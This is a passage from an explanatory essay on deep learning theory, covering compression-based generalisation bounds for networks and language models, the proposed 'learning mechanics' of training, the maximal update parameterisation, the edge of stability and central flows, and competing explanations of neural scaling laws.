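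The experiment ruled out the explanation that networks generalise because their capacity is limited, but it did not refute any theorem. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026), a philosophical study of the puzzle, explains that a class of models needs limited capacity to have a guarantee that holds for every possible source of data. A class without that guarantee may still do well on one particular source, such as photographs.

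Zhang and colleagues looked for a replacement in linear models, where gradient descent that starts from zero ends at the solution with the smallest weights among all those that fit the data. But smaller weights did not reliably mean lower test error. On a set of handwritten digits, preprocessing the images halved the test error from 1.2% to 0.6%, yet the norm of the weights (the square root of the sum of their squares) rose from about 220 to 390. The researchers concluded that nobody had yet found a precise measure by which these enormous networks are simple.

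Double descent, which Mikhail Belkin and colleagues described in 2019, also conflicts with the U-shaped curve. As a model grows, its test error falls and then rises, as the textbooks say, but past the size at which the model can fit the training data perfectly, the error falls again, sometimes below its earlier minimum. Linear models show how this can happen. With exactly as many parameters as examples, only one setting of the parameters fits the data, noise included, so training ends there. With more parameters, many settings fit, and training can end at one with small weights. Wilson writes that Manfred Opper and colleagues published an example in 1989, before modern deep learning, and that double descent also occurs in linear models and in collections of decision trees.

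### Wilson's case for the old theory

Wilson explains the random-label result with a much simpler model, a polynomial with powers of x up to 150. It can pass through almost any set of points, but Wilson adds a penalty on each coefficient that grows steeply with the power. If the points lie on a straight line, the fit is a straight line, because using higher powers would increase the penalty without improving the fit. If the points are pure noise, the fit uses the high powers and reproduces the noise. Like Zhang's networks, this polynomial can memorise noise and still generalise when there is a pattern, and few people would say it requires a new theory. Wilson calls such a preference for simple solutions a soft inductive bias, because it does not rule out other solutions.

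The mathematics that goes with this idea changes one step of the classical argument. Multiplying by the number of models treats them all alike, and nothing requires that. Suppose that, before seeing the data, someone fixes a file format for models. They can then allot a model whose file is K bits long a fraction 2^(−K) of the permitted failure probability δ. In a format where no file is the beginning of another, these fractions add up to at most one. The same reasoning as before now shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

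true error ≤ training error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

Here K is the compressed size of the trained model in bits. (An ordinary file needs a few extra bits to mark where it ends.) The formula no longer includes the size of the class, so a network with billions of weights can have a good guarantee if it compresses well after training.

With a million training examples and δ = 0.05, the bound adds about 0.08 to the training error of a model that compresses to 20,000 bits (2.5 kilobytes). If that model's training error is 5%, its true error is at most about 13%. For a model that compresses only to 100 million bits (12.5 megabytes), the bound adds about 5.9, which is useless because error can't exceed 1. The added term reaches 1 at about 2.9 bits per training example, so the guarantee is useful only if the compressed model is well below that size.

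The same arithmetic distinguishes learning from memorising. Anyone who has the memorising network and the photographs can recover all 50,000 random labels. Each random choice among ten classes contains 3.3 bits, so no format could be expected to compress that network much below 166,000 bits, and the formula then adds more than 1. This minimum doesn't apply to a network trained on true labels. Zhang and colleagues later proposed that any good measure of generalisation must differ between real and random labels. Compressed size meets this requirement, unlike capacity, so Wilson offers it as the precise measure of simplicity that they had found missing.

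The guarantees for image networks can be fairly tight. Wilson cites a network with millions of weights whose error on CIFAR-10 is at most 16.6%, with 95% confidence. Textbooks had versions of the formula before 2016, along with a closely related one, PAC-Bayes, which applies to a probability distribution over models instead of a single model. Later advances were mostly in compressing networks.

### Guarantees for language models

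The formula is harder to apply to language models because it assumes independent examples, whereas successive words depend on each other, and because a model's loss on a single word has no upper limit. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, counted whole documents as examples and mixed a little random guessing into the model's predictions to cap the loss. They trained GPT-2, a model with 124 million weights, by letting only a small set of numbers vary, so that the result would compress.

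They measured loss in bits per token, a token being a word or part of a word. Random guessing scores 15.62, and they could guarantee that the restricted model would score 12.12 or lower. This was the first bound for a language model that beat guessing, but the restricted model often wrote ungrammatical text. Its measured loss was 10.53, against 4.35 for GPT-2 trained normally. The bound for the normal version was 70.76, which is meaningless because it is worse than guessing.

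A year later, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, treated each token as an example, using mathematics that allows for dependence between tokens. With 1.2 trillion tokens, they could handle much larger files. They proved that the 7-billion-weight version of Meta's LLaMA2, stored at two bits per weight, gets the next token wrong at most 47.5% of the time, compared with almost 100% for random guessing.

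This guarantee covers only new continuations of passages the researchers had already sampled, not new passages. Lotfi and colleagues reply that so many next words are often plausible that predicting well still requires generalisation. They also took GPT-2 models of several sizes, estimated the quantity that the guarantee bounds, and found that it closely tracked the models' performance on other tasks.

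For the 70-billion-weight LLaMA2, a better model, the bound on the error was worse, at 58.3%, because the formula includes a term that grows with model size. Two bits for each of 7 billion weights, spread over 1.2 trillion tokens, add roughly 0.06 to the bound, while 70 billion weights add about 0.20. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) considers models whose training data grow with their size, at about twenty tokens per weight. The size penalty per token then stays level, and since larger models have steadier losses and can be compressed with less damage, the bounds tighten with scale. The theory gets the direction of the trend right, but the bounds are still loose. In a rough example, the paper bounds the gap between training and test loss at about 1.8 nats per token (a nat is 1.44 bits), when the training loss itself is around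 2 and the observed gap is extremely small.

Work in 2026 has mostly tried to derive bounds by counting something less numerous than a model's weights. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) counts about 16,000 internal features of Google's Gemma-2B instead of its billions of weights. It bounds the loss at 13.6 bits, compared with a measured loss of 6.4 bits and 18.0 bits for guessing. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) covers only a hate-speech classifier trained on top of a language model.

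*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) gives the tightest results. It studies models given extra training on tasks a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. The researchers took the original model as given and counted only the bits needed to describe what the extra training changed. In four domains, the guaranteed accuracy was within 6–11% of the measured accuracy. The guarantee requires that the original model never saw the practice problems, which is hard to confirm when a model was trained on much of the web. It also doesn't explain the abilities the model already had.

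### Whether a guarantee is an explanation

Compression bounds, if they are worth having, are useful mainly as explanations, because an ordinary test gives a much better practical guarantee. Suppose an engineer sets aside 10,000 photographs and doesn't use them to train or choose the model. K then drops out of the formula, and at 95% confidence the true error is at most 1.2 percentage points above the error on those photographs, with no compression needed. Both guarantees hold only for data from the same source, so neither would have shown how a given copy of BERT handles sentences with subject and object swapped.

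These bounds can explain only so much, because they are computed after training. In Wilson's recipe, a researcher trains a network with any method, measures its training error, compresses it, and puts the file size into the formula. The bound therefore takes K as an input and cannot predict it. The formula also has no term for how anyone found the final model, so it can't explain why the search succeeds. Zhu and colleagues exploit this omission. They train a large, unrestricted "teacher" first, then train a tiny, highly compressible update to imitate it, and the teacher's size doesn't loosen the bound.

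Sterkenburg and colleagues object to the appeal to simplicity itself. In classical theory, simplicity is a property of a whole class of models, and a theorem connects it to generalisation. The newer accounts rely on a preference for simple individual models, but how simple a model is depends on the language that describes it, and changing the file format can make a short model long. They acknowledge that compression bounds apply to individual models, but reply that such a bound is tight only when the models that fit the data happen to be short in the chosen format, which is an assumption about the data.

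This is a good objection to the explanation but not to the guarantee, which holds however complicated the world is. The formula would still be true if someone chose a format that gave short files to bizarre functions, but it would be useless because none of those functions would recognise a frog. Remarkably, functions that do recognise frogs, or continue sentences, have fairly short files in ordinary formats. Wilson's bound shows what follows from that fact but doesn't explain it.

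Wilson has a partial account of the preference for simplicity. Some solutions are flat, meaning that their weights can shift a little without raising the loss. Such weights can be specified with fewer digits, so flat solutions compress well. They also make up more of the possible weight settings, and training may find them simply because there are so many of them. In one experiment that Wilson cites, researchers drew weights at random until they found a network with low loss, and it generalised about as well as networks trained in the usual way. Random guessing is infeasible for large networks, so this is evidence only about small ones. It suggests that gradient descent need not be the main source of the preference for simplicity, although training dynamics could still strengthen it.

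Wilson does not explain why simple solutions take up so much room, or why they take up more of it as networks grow. The evidence that larger models compress better is also uneven. With the training data held fixed, Lotfi and colleagues found in 2023 that bounds for larger versions of GPT-2 improved only from 12.12 bits to between 11.95 and 12.10, and they wrote that the mechanism "is not clear". The LLaMA2 bounds got worse as the models grew, but this was almost inevitable because the format used two bits for every weight. A preference for simplicity also does not always help. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite work finding that the bias of standard networks is close to ideal for classifying images but unsuited to some other tasks, such as learning from tables of data, so part of the answer probably lies in the structure of the data.

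Wilson's argument refutes the claim that the random-label experiment made the old mathematics obsolete. A network that can memorise anything can still have a provable guarantee, and theorists could have said so before 2016, so this narrower puzzle didn't require a breakthrough. The larger puzzle is why training on photographs or text produces a network that compresses at all. Solving it would mean predicting K from the data and the architecture before training, and neither Wilson nor the researchers who compute these bounds claim to be able to do that.

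## Building a mechanics of training

To predict before training how far a network will compress, researchers need a theory of training itself. In April 2026, Jamie Simon and thirteen colleagues argued in a survey, revised in November, that such a theory is already emerging. They call it learning mechanics because training moves a network through the space of possible weights much as forces move an object through physical space. They don't expect a single insight to complete it. In an interview with Imbue, an AI company that funds the work, Simon described pockets of understanding that researchers can widen and eventually join up over "the next decade or so". If they are right, the theory will come from accumulating existing ideas, without a breakthrough in the sense used here.

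### Five lines of evidence

The survey sorts progress so far into five groups and gives each a counterpart in physics.

| Line of evidence | Example in neural networks | Counterpart in physics |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified cases with exact solutions | Networks without their nonlinear steps | The hydrogen atom |
| Limits that make a system simpler | Infinitely wide layers | A gas with infinitely many particles |
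| Short empirical laws | Scaling laws, the edge of stability | Ohm's law, Hooke's law |
| Settings with separable effects | Rules for choosing the learning rate | The Reynolds number |
| Behaviour common to many systems | Similar internal representations in different networks | Different materials behaving alike near a phase transition |

These don't all support the claim equally. An exact solution is a piece of theory, even if it covers only a simplified network, whereas an empirical law still needs a theory to explain it. Researchers also disagree about how similar the representations in different networks are.

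The survey proposes a narrower theory than its title suggests. Learning mechanics would mostly predict averages and totals, such as the loss, and would leave out individual weights. Simon and colleagues compare a theory with full detail to a map as big as the world, which would be of little use. They expect learning mechanics to fail for many small or handcrafted networks. They also say it will be too low-level to answer questions about meaning on its own, since nobody can write down a formula for distinguishing dogs from cats.

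### Why strong patterns come first

Suppose the two-weight network from the first section no longer turns negative values into zero. Its output is then v × w × x. A single weight equal to vw could compute the same thing, but having two weights still changes how the network learns.

*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) shows how this happens in deep linear networks, which have whole layers of such neurons. The paper splits the relationship between inputs and outputs into components, each of which pairs an input pattern with an output pattern. A component's strength s measures how strongly the two patterns go together. In data about living things, the distinction between plants and animals gives a strong component because it affects many features, while the difference between two kinds of finch gives a weak one.

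In a network with two layers of weights, each component has a total weight a leading into the hidden layer and a total weight b leading out of it. The product u = ab measures how much of the component the network has learned, and learning is complete when u = s. If the steps are very small, gradient descent gives

τ da/dt = b(s − ab)

τ db/dt = a(s − ab)

where the time scale τ is one divided by the learning rate. Each weight's growth depends on the size of the other, as in the toy network. If a and b start equal, they stay equal, and their product follows

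τ du/dt = 2u(s − u)

Growth is slow while u is small, speeds up, and then levels off as u approaches s. From a starting value u₀, the network has learned half of the component after

t = (τ/2s) ln((s − u₀)/u₀)

With u₀ = 0.01, that takes about 0.75τ for a component with s = 4 and about 2.3τ for one with s = 1.

| Time | Share learned, s = 4 | Share learned, s = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 1% |
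| 0.75τ | 50% | 4% |
| 1.5τ | over 99% | 17% |
| 2.3τ | over 99% | 50% |
| 4τ | over 99% | 97% |

A one-layer network starting from zero would take 0.69τ to learn half of either component, so the order in which the network learns them comes from the second layer. The loss also stays level before the network learns each component and then drops quickly, so training can improve suddenly without a sudden cause.

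This partly answers the question that Wilson left open. If training stops at 1.5τ, the network contains the strong component and little else. A table of weights linking 1,000 inputs to 1,000 outputs has a million entries, but a single component takes only about 2,000 numbers to write down. So gradient descent passes through highly compressible solutions first, even without a penalty for complexity. These solutions will also generalise if the strong components in the data are real patterns and the weak ones are mostly noise.

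The exact solution requires uncorrelated inputs and specially arranged starting weights. In simulations, Saxe and colleagues found that linear networks with small random starting weights followed the predicted curves fairly closely. A network with a nonlinear hidden layer, trained on 32 items whose features followed a family tree, did too. They warned that this agreement probably depends on the task. Simon and colleagues cite later experiments in which ordinary networks often learned simpler functions before more complex ones, though no comparably short equation describes how they learn.

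The equations also imply a conservation law: a² − b² stays fixed as a and b grow. The law comes from a symmetry, since doubling one weight and halving the other leaves the output unchanged. In physics, such symmetries also come with conserved quantities. In the two-weight network, v² − w² starts at 0.75 and is 0.63 after one step and 0.61 after two. The value drifts because the law is exact only for infinitely small steps. Researchers have since derived similar laws for ordinary nonlinear networks.

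Deep linear networks also help explain why training rarely gets stuck, as researchers long feared it would. Their loss is not convex, but every point where the gradient vanishes is either a best solution or a saddle point, from which some direction leads down. *Toward a Science of Intelligence* (Ganguli, 2026) extends the idea to other networks with an argument from the physics of complex systems. At a poor local minimum, the loss must rise in every direction. If each direction independently had an even chance of going up, the chance that 30 directions all did would be about one in a billion, and real networks have billions of directions. Directions in a real network are not independent, so this is an intuition rather than a proof, and Ganguli says only that it "may play a key role".

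### Two kinds of infinite width

Physicists can say more about a gas with 10²⁰ particles than about one with a hundred, because individual differences average out. Neurons can average out in a similar way, but the result depends on how the network scales its output. Take a network with one hidden layer of n neurons:

output = c × (v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + … + vₙhₙ)

At the start the weights are random, so the n terms mostly cancel and their sum is only about √n. Setting c = 1/√n therefore makes the initial output about 1. Training changes the terms in a coordinated way, so the changes add up instead of cancelling. If each term changes by 1/√n, the sum changes by √n and the output by about 1. With 10,000 neurons, each term has to change by only about 1%, and this change approaches zero as the number of neurons grows. The network learns to give the right outputs while its neurons keep responding to the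 same things as before.

If c = 1/n, the output starts near zero, and each term has to change by about 1 to change the output by 1. The neurons therefore have to change how they respond to inputs, however wide the network is, so the network learns features. Simon and colleagues call training "lazy" when the features stay frozen and "rich" when they change. They repeated an experiment in which a network of 200 neurons had to imitate a network of three neurons. When they multiplied the output by 0.1, the weights turned until they clustered around the three directions that mattered. When they multiplied it by 30, the loss still fell, but the weights barely moved.

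The lazy regime has an almost complete theory. Because the weights hardly move, the output is close to a linear function of them, and training depends on a fixed quantity called the neural tangent kernel:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

Here ∇f(x) lists how much the output for input x would change as each weight increases, so K measures how much a training step on x′ changes the output for x. Given K, one can calculate the trained network's outputs without training it, and researchers have used K to predict test error accurately. But a network with frozen features usually needs many more examples than a real one, so the theory overestimates how much data ordinary training needs. The theory may describe fine-tuning better, since some recent evidence suggests that language models change almost linearly during this last, lighter stage of training.

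Many theorists assume that real networks are rough approximations to infinite ones, as a weather model's grid approximates the continuous atmosphere. Simon and colleagues call this the Discretization Hypothesis and say that a benefit of finite size that nobody could get in any other way would refute it. The hypothesis remains unproved, though much of the work on infinite width would make little sense without it.

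### Carrying a learning rate to a larger model

The study of infinite width has one well-known practical result, a rule for adjusting the learning rate to a network's width. Companies can't afford to train their largest models several times to find the best learning rate, so they tune small models and try to carry the settings over, which often fails. Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, changes every weight by roughly the learning rate η, whatever the size of the gradient. Coordinated changes to a neuron's n input weights shift its signal by about nη. In a network four times as wide, the same learning rate shifts the signal four times as far, so η for those weights should be a quarter as large.

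The maximal update parameterisation, or µP, consists of this rule and similar ones for the other layers and for the starting weights. It also follows from the mathematics of infinitely wide networks, where any scaling that keeps training from exploding or stalling either freezes the features or lets them change. µP is the scaling that lets the features of every layer change as much as possible.

In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) tested whether settings then carry over to larger models. In a plain network that classified CIFAR-10 photographs, the best learning rate under the usual scaling changed about tenfold as the width grew from 256 to 8,192. Under µP it stayed nearly the same. They then tuned a language model with 40 million weights and used its settings for one with 6.7 billion. The large model beat the published results of the same-sized GPT-3 model, and the tuning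 took 7% as much compute as the training.

Like Carnot's formula, µP began as a calculation about an ideal case and showed engineers what to change. But the ideal case explains less of µP's success than it first seemed to. The rules assume that training changes a layer's weights in directions that line up with its inputs, while the existing weights, being random, do not line up. In *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025) measured this alignment in language models with up to a billion weights and found that the assumption holds only briefly. For the rest of training, a wide network should change its weights by the same proportion as a narrow one.

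Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, achieves this. Later in training, the size of a step relative to the weights is proportional to √(ηλ), where λ is the rate of decay. If a network is 16 times as wide, µP divides η by 16, which makes the relative steps four times smaller. Practitioners had already found that learning rates transfer well only if they also multiply λ by 16, which restores the relative steps to their old size and cancels µP's correction. Kosson and colleagues conclude that µP mainly makes the start of training gentler, and they could largely replace it with a different warm-up schedule. So for most of training, the theory behind the recipe does not explain why it works.

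Curve fitting may also work better. Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, trained models with between 550 million and 3 billion weights at several learning rates and fitted a formula to the best ones:

best learning rate ∝ N^(−0.22) × D^(−0.35)

Here N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. Doubling N lowers the best learning rate by about 14%, and doubling D lowers it by about 22%. Models with 4 billion and 12 billion weights, each trained on 500 billion tokens, scored better on two exam-style tests with rates from this formula than with rates carried over with µP. The result supports the complaint in *Quick Paper Review* that engineers could have managed without the theory, though it is one laboratory's comparison, and a fitted formula can fail outside the range of its data.

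### What laboratories use

The companies with the strongest models publish little about how they train them, so the evidence of what they use is indirect. Kosson and colleagues collected some clues. Meta trained Llama 4 with an internal technique called MetaP, configuration files for xAI's Grok-2 suggest that it used µP, and OpenAI's report on GPT-4 cites *Tensor Programs V*, which OpenAI staff co-wrote. The citation is only weak evidence that OpenAI used µP, but several developers that do publish their methods, including Cohere and the Falcon team, have used versions of it. Simon told Imbue that µP was in wide use "around the GPT-4, GPT-5 era" and has since become part of how people think about scaling. He also said large laboratories have whole teams studying how each setting should change with scale. Simon has a stake in the theory's reputation, but his account fits the other clues.

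Research in 2026 has extended the method to mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. *Complete-muE* (2026) tuned a small ordinary model once and carried the settings to mixture-of-experts models eight times as wide. A single learning rate worked for four image and video tasks. *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026) used small runs to predict the learning rate for a much larger model, which had 155 billion weights and was trained on 10 trillion tokens. The full run took about 98 times as much computation as all the small runs together. The loss never spiked, so the rate was at least safe. Only a second full run at another rate, which the method is meant to avoid, could show whether it was the best.

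Simon and colleagues also give theory some credit for new training rules such as Muon, which adjusts a whole matrix of weights at once instead of treating each weight separately. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports that Muon matched or beat AdamW, the version of Adam with weight decay, on two models with 30 billion and 72 billion weights. Muon also kept improving as the batches of training examples grew, while AdamW did not. Theory helped inspire Muon but has not explained why it works so well. In their survey, Simon and colleagues list as an open problem why Adam and Muon consistently beat plain gradient descent on large language models.

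### Training at the edge of stability

Classical theory sets a limit on the learning rate. Suppose the loss along one direction is a bowl, ½Sx², where x is the distance from the bottom and S is the curvature. Each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies x by 1 − ηS. With η = 0.01 and S = 150, the factor is −0.5, so each step jumps across the bowl and lands half as far from the bottom. With S = 210, the factor is −1.1, so each step lands 10% farther away, and after 50 steps x is 117 times as large. Training is stable only if S stays below 2/η, which is 200 here.

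The curvature of a network's loss varies with direction, and the largest curvature is called the sharpness. (It is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss.) In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and other researchers reported that the sharpness usually rises to 2/η and then hovers there for the rest of training, a condition they named the edge of stability. This was surprising because one would expect successful training to keep the sharpness safely below 2/η.

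*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical run, in which a small image classifier was trained with η = 0.01. The sharpness reached 200 after about 2,900 steps. The weights began to swing back and forth along the sharpest direction, as the classical theory predicts, and the swings grew until the loss went up. Then the sharpness suddenly fell below 200 and the swings died away. This cycle repeated, and the loss kept falling over the long run.

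Theorists had missed the cause because they usually approximate the loss with a bowl of fixed curvature, while the curvature in a real network changes from place to place. When the weights are a distance x from the middle of the valley, the gradient contains an extra term, ½x²∇S, where ∇S gives how fast the sharpness rises as each weight increases. A step against the gradient therefore also reduces the sharpness. Doubling the size of the swings quadruples this reduction, so the instability corrects itself as the swings grow.

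Following each swing is very hard, especially when several directions become unstable together. Cohen and colleagues instead calculated the average path through the swings, which they call the central flow. For one unstable direction it is

dw/dt = −η [∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)]

Here w stands for all the weights and σ² is the average squared size of the swings. The formula needs no fitted constant, because only one value of σ² keeps the sharpness at exactly 2/η:

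σ² = 2 (∇S · (−∇L)) / ‖∇S‖²

At this value, the swings reduce the sharpness as fast as ordinary training increases it. The learning rate therefore determines how sharp a region the network can enter, as well as how fast it trains.

Cohen and colleagues tested the central flow on six kinds of network, including a transformer, the design behind most language models. The predicted weights generally stayed close to the real weights over long stretches of training, and the predicted loss curves matched smoothed versions of the real curves. The usual approximation, which ignores the swings, drifted away from the real weights once training reached the edge of stability. The central flow was less accurate at high learning rates, after very large spikes, and in networks that use functions with a sharp bend, such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero.

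They also derived an equation for RMSProp, a simpler relative of Adam. The equation includes RMSProp's tendency to avoid sharp regions, and when they removed that tendency, the loss fell more slowly. RMSProp takes larger steps where the loss is flatter, so steering towards flat regions speeds up training.

This is probably the most precise result in the survey, and it shows that the exact path through the swings hardly matters in the long run. Wolfram would call that a pocket of reducibility. But nobody can use the equation to skip the training, because solving it means repeatedly calculating the network's gradients and curvatures. This takes so much computation that the tests covered only small networks. The tests also used the whole training set at each step, whereas real training uses a random batch of examples, and nobody knows whether an equally good equation exists for that. Work on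 these questions continues, and *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (November 2026) connects the equation with two related models.

Two larger gaps remain. No one has explained quantitatively why the sharpness rises in realistic networks. The equation also treats the loss as a black box, so it doesn't show which layers are responsible or how avoiding sharp regions affects what the network learns.

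### Whether this will become a theory of deep learning

*Quick Paper Review*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, finds the case for some theory stronger than the case for a broad or useful one. The reviewer reports that engineers who work on language models have not found academic learning mechanics useful. This seems to contradict what Simon told Imbue, but they may be counting different things. The reviewer discounts even µP, because much of it can be derived from a simple linear network. However, solvable linear networks are the survey's first line of evidence, so a derivation from one counts in the theory's favour. It does undercut the need for the much heavier mathematics of infinite width.

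One objection that Simon and colleagues raise and answer is that competent people have looked for a theory for decades without finding it. They reply that deep learning has succeeded only recently, that researchers can now check ideas quickly against experiments, and that the field has grown and drawn in physicists and neuroscientists. They add that major sciences have usually taken several decades to develop. The reviewer points out that the theory of 2016 was sophisticated too, and turned out to be even less relevant. The central flow is a better answer to this than any appeal to history, because it predicts a loss curve that anyone can compare with the real one. The capacity bounds of 2016 could guarantee only that a network was no worse than guessing.

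Simon and colleagues agree with sceptics that building a theory up to large language models will take a long time, but they expect "local theories" of particular parts to be useful in the meantime. Their examples include µP and methods based on the neural tangent kernel that estimate which training examples influenced a given output. This hope is reasonable, but µP is a reason for some caution, because its rules helped engineers train large models before anyone noticed that the reasons for them stop holding early in training.

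People mostly care about how models behave, and a theory of gradients seems remote from that. Simon and colleagues reply that neural networks need study at three levels. Learning mechanics would be the physics, mechanistic interpretability the biology, and the study of a model's abilities, personality and goals the psychology. In the interview, Simon added that nobody could explain cognition from quantum physics alone, but that explaining why neurons fire would be impossible without atomic physics. The history of biology supports him only partly. In 1952, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley explained the nerve impulse with equations for electric currents carried by sodium and potassium ions. They needed some physics and chemistry, but they worked decades before anyone saw the atomic structure of the ion channels. Darwin needed even less physics and chemistry to explain evolution. Biologists often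 made progress before physicists could help them, so interpretability researchers don't need to wait for learning mechanics.

Both fields have already studied the network that learned to do modular addition with Fourier transforms. Daniel Kunin, who co-led the survey, told Imbue that he, Simon and others have proved why training leads to Fourier features. They studied networks whose starting weights are close to zero. These networks stay near one saddle point for a while, then move quickly to the next, learning a new feature each time, much as a deep linear network learns one component after another. Modular addition is an easy case because mathematicians understand its structure completely, and Kunin hopes to extend the work to tasks where nobody knows the right features in advance.

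The reviewer notes that learning mechanics could not be used to audit a particular model, and Simon and colleagues aim to predict average behaviour accurately. Such a theory might predict how widely the hundred copies of BERT would vary in their scores on the swapped sentences, and perhaps which changes to the data would narrow the range.

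## Scaling laws, which predict without explaining

Developers can already predict a large model's average loss very well before they train it. They train a series of small models, plot each one's loss against the computation it used, and extend the curve. Simon and colleagues count these scaling laws among the short empirical laws that support their case for a theory, although researchers found them by experiment rather than deriving them from a theory.

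### The power law and its history

A scaling law usually has the form

L = a × C^(−α)

where L is the loss, C is the computation spent on training, and researchers fit the constants a and α to measured losses. On a graph with logarithmic axes, this is a straight line with slope −α. If α = 0.05, ten times the computation multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, which lowers it by about 11%.

| Computation | Loss |
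|---|---|
| 1× | 3.50 |
| 10× | 3.12 |
| 100× | 2.78 |
| 10,000× | 2.21 |
| 1,000,000× | 1.75 |

Anyone could calculate the remaining rows of this made-up example from the first two, and would find that halving the loss takes about a million times as much computation.

Hestness and colleagues at Baidu, in *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), varied the amount of training data in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. In all four, the error fell as a power of the amount of data, with exponents between about 0.07 and 0.35. Existing theory mostly predicted 0.5 or 1. Better network designs reduced the error at every amount of data but didn't seem to change the exponent.

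Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI followed with *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion weights, not counting those that encode the vocabulary, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. The exponents were 0.076 for model size, 0.095 for data and 0.050 for computation. They concluded that a developer with ten times the computation should make the model about five times as large and use only about twice as much data.

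This advice turned out to be wrong. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion weights, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted

L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

Here N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens. The constant E, about 1.69, is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data, because text is partly unpredictable. According to this fit, size and data should grow in equal proportion. The team checked this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This used the same amount of computation as an earlier model with 280 billion weights trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on nearly every test. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed much of the earlier mistake to the learning rate, which the OpenAI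 team had not adjusted to the length of each run. The 2020 lines were just as straight, so a good fit does not guarantee that the experimenter varied the right things.

The forecasts can still be impressive. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) describes how the company predicted GPT-4's loss on OpenAI's internal code from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation.

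### The comparison with Kepler

Scaling laws resemble Johannes Kepler's third law more closely than Ptolemy's astronomy, which had dozens of fitted numbers where a scaling law has two to five. Kepler's law is also a power law, in which a planet's year grows as its distance from the Sun to the power 3/2. Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the Sun as Earth is, so the law predicts a year of 5.2^1.5, or 11.9, Earth years, which is correct. Kepler found the law in astronomical observations and published it in 1619, with no derivation that anyone would accept today.

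In 1687 Isaac Newton derived the exponent in Kepler's third law from a force that weakens with the square of distance. If gravity weakened with the cube of distance, the exponent for circular orbits would be 2 instead of 3/2. Newton's theory also explained that planets depart slightly from Kepler's laws because they pull on one another. Theorists have only begun to explain scaling laws in this way, and have so far derived one kind of exponent, on small collections of text.

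Simon and colleagues list laws, including Kepler's, Boyle's and Ohm's, that scientists discovered as regularities and explained later. They think neural networks will probably follow this pattern. But their list, like LeCun's list of technologies, contains only successes. The Titius–Bode rule, an eighteenth-century formula for the distances of the planets, fitted every planet then known and later fitted Uranus, but it put Neptune almost 30% too far out. Astronomers never agreed on an explanation for it. The exponents of scaling laws also vary with the data, unlike Kepler's exponent, which is the same for every planet, so there may be no single number to explain.

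### Rival explanations of the exponent

Simon and colleagues write that "we still do not know" why loss follows a power law or what sets the exponent. Three explanations have received much of the attention.

One of them, by Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan, uses the dimension of the data, the number of independent ways in which examples can vary. Suppose a network approximates the right answer by dividing a d-dimensional space into regions and fitting a simple function in each. Halving the width of the regions requires 2^d times as many, so improvement is slow when d is large. For a smooth target and a squared error, the loss falls as the fourth power of the width, which gives an exponent of 4/d for model size. The 0.076 that OpenAI measured would imply about 53 dimensions. That figure is hard to check because different methods of estimating the dimension of text can give different answers.

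In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), Michaud and colleagues suppose instead that a network learns separate skills, starting with the most commonly needed. If the k-th skill is needed with a frequency proportional to k^(−(1+α)), then the skills a network still lacks after learning n of them contribute a loss proportional to n^(−α). A network twice as large learns twice as many skills. Each skill can appear suddenly while the average loss over thousands of skills falls smoothly, and Michaud and colleagues saw this happen in an artificial task made of many small puzzles.

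The skills account also predicts how the exponents for size and data are related. If a network needs some minimum number of examples to learn a skill, the exponent for data should be α/(1+α), where α is the exponent for size, so it should always be smaller than α. Hoffmann's team found an exponent of 0.34 for size, which gives a prediction of 0.25 for data, fairly close to the 0.28 they found. But a 2024 reanalysis of the same runs put the exponents at about 0.35 for size and 0.37 for data, and OpenAI's exponent for data was also larger than its exponent for size. At least the simplest version of the account is therefore probably wrong for language models.

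*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu et al., 2025) focuses on the network more than the data and assumes superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap. Two random directions in m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so interference between features, and with it the loss, should be inversely proportional to the network's width. Larger models are usually deeper as well as wider, and if the number of weights grows as the cube of the width, the exponent for model size is 1/3. This is very close to Hoffmann's 0.34, and the paper reports that the losses of openly available language models fall with width at nearly the predicted rate.

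All of these accounts predict a straight line on a logarithmic graph, so finding one doesn't show which account is right, and more than one mechanism could be at work. The accounts differ on what would change the slope. If the dimension of the data or the frequency of skills sets the exponent, different text should give a different exponent, but if interference sets it, the text should matter much less. Simon and colleagues add that details of the architecture and the training rule may matter too.

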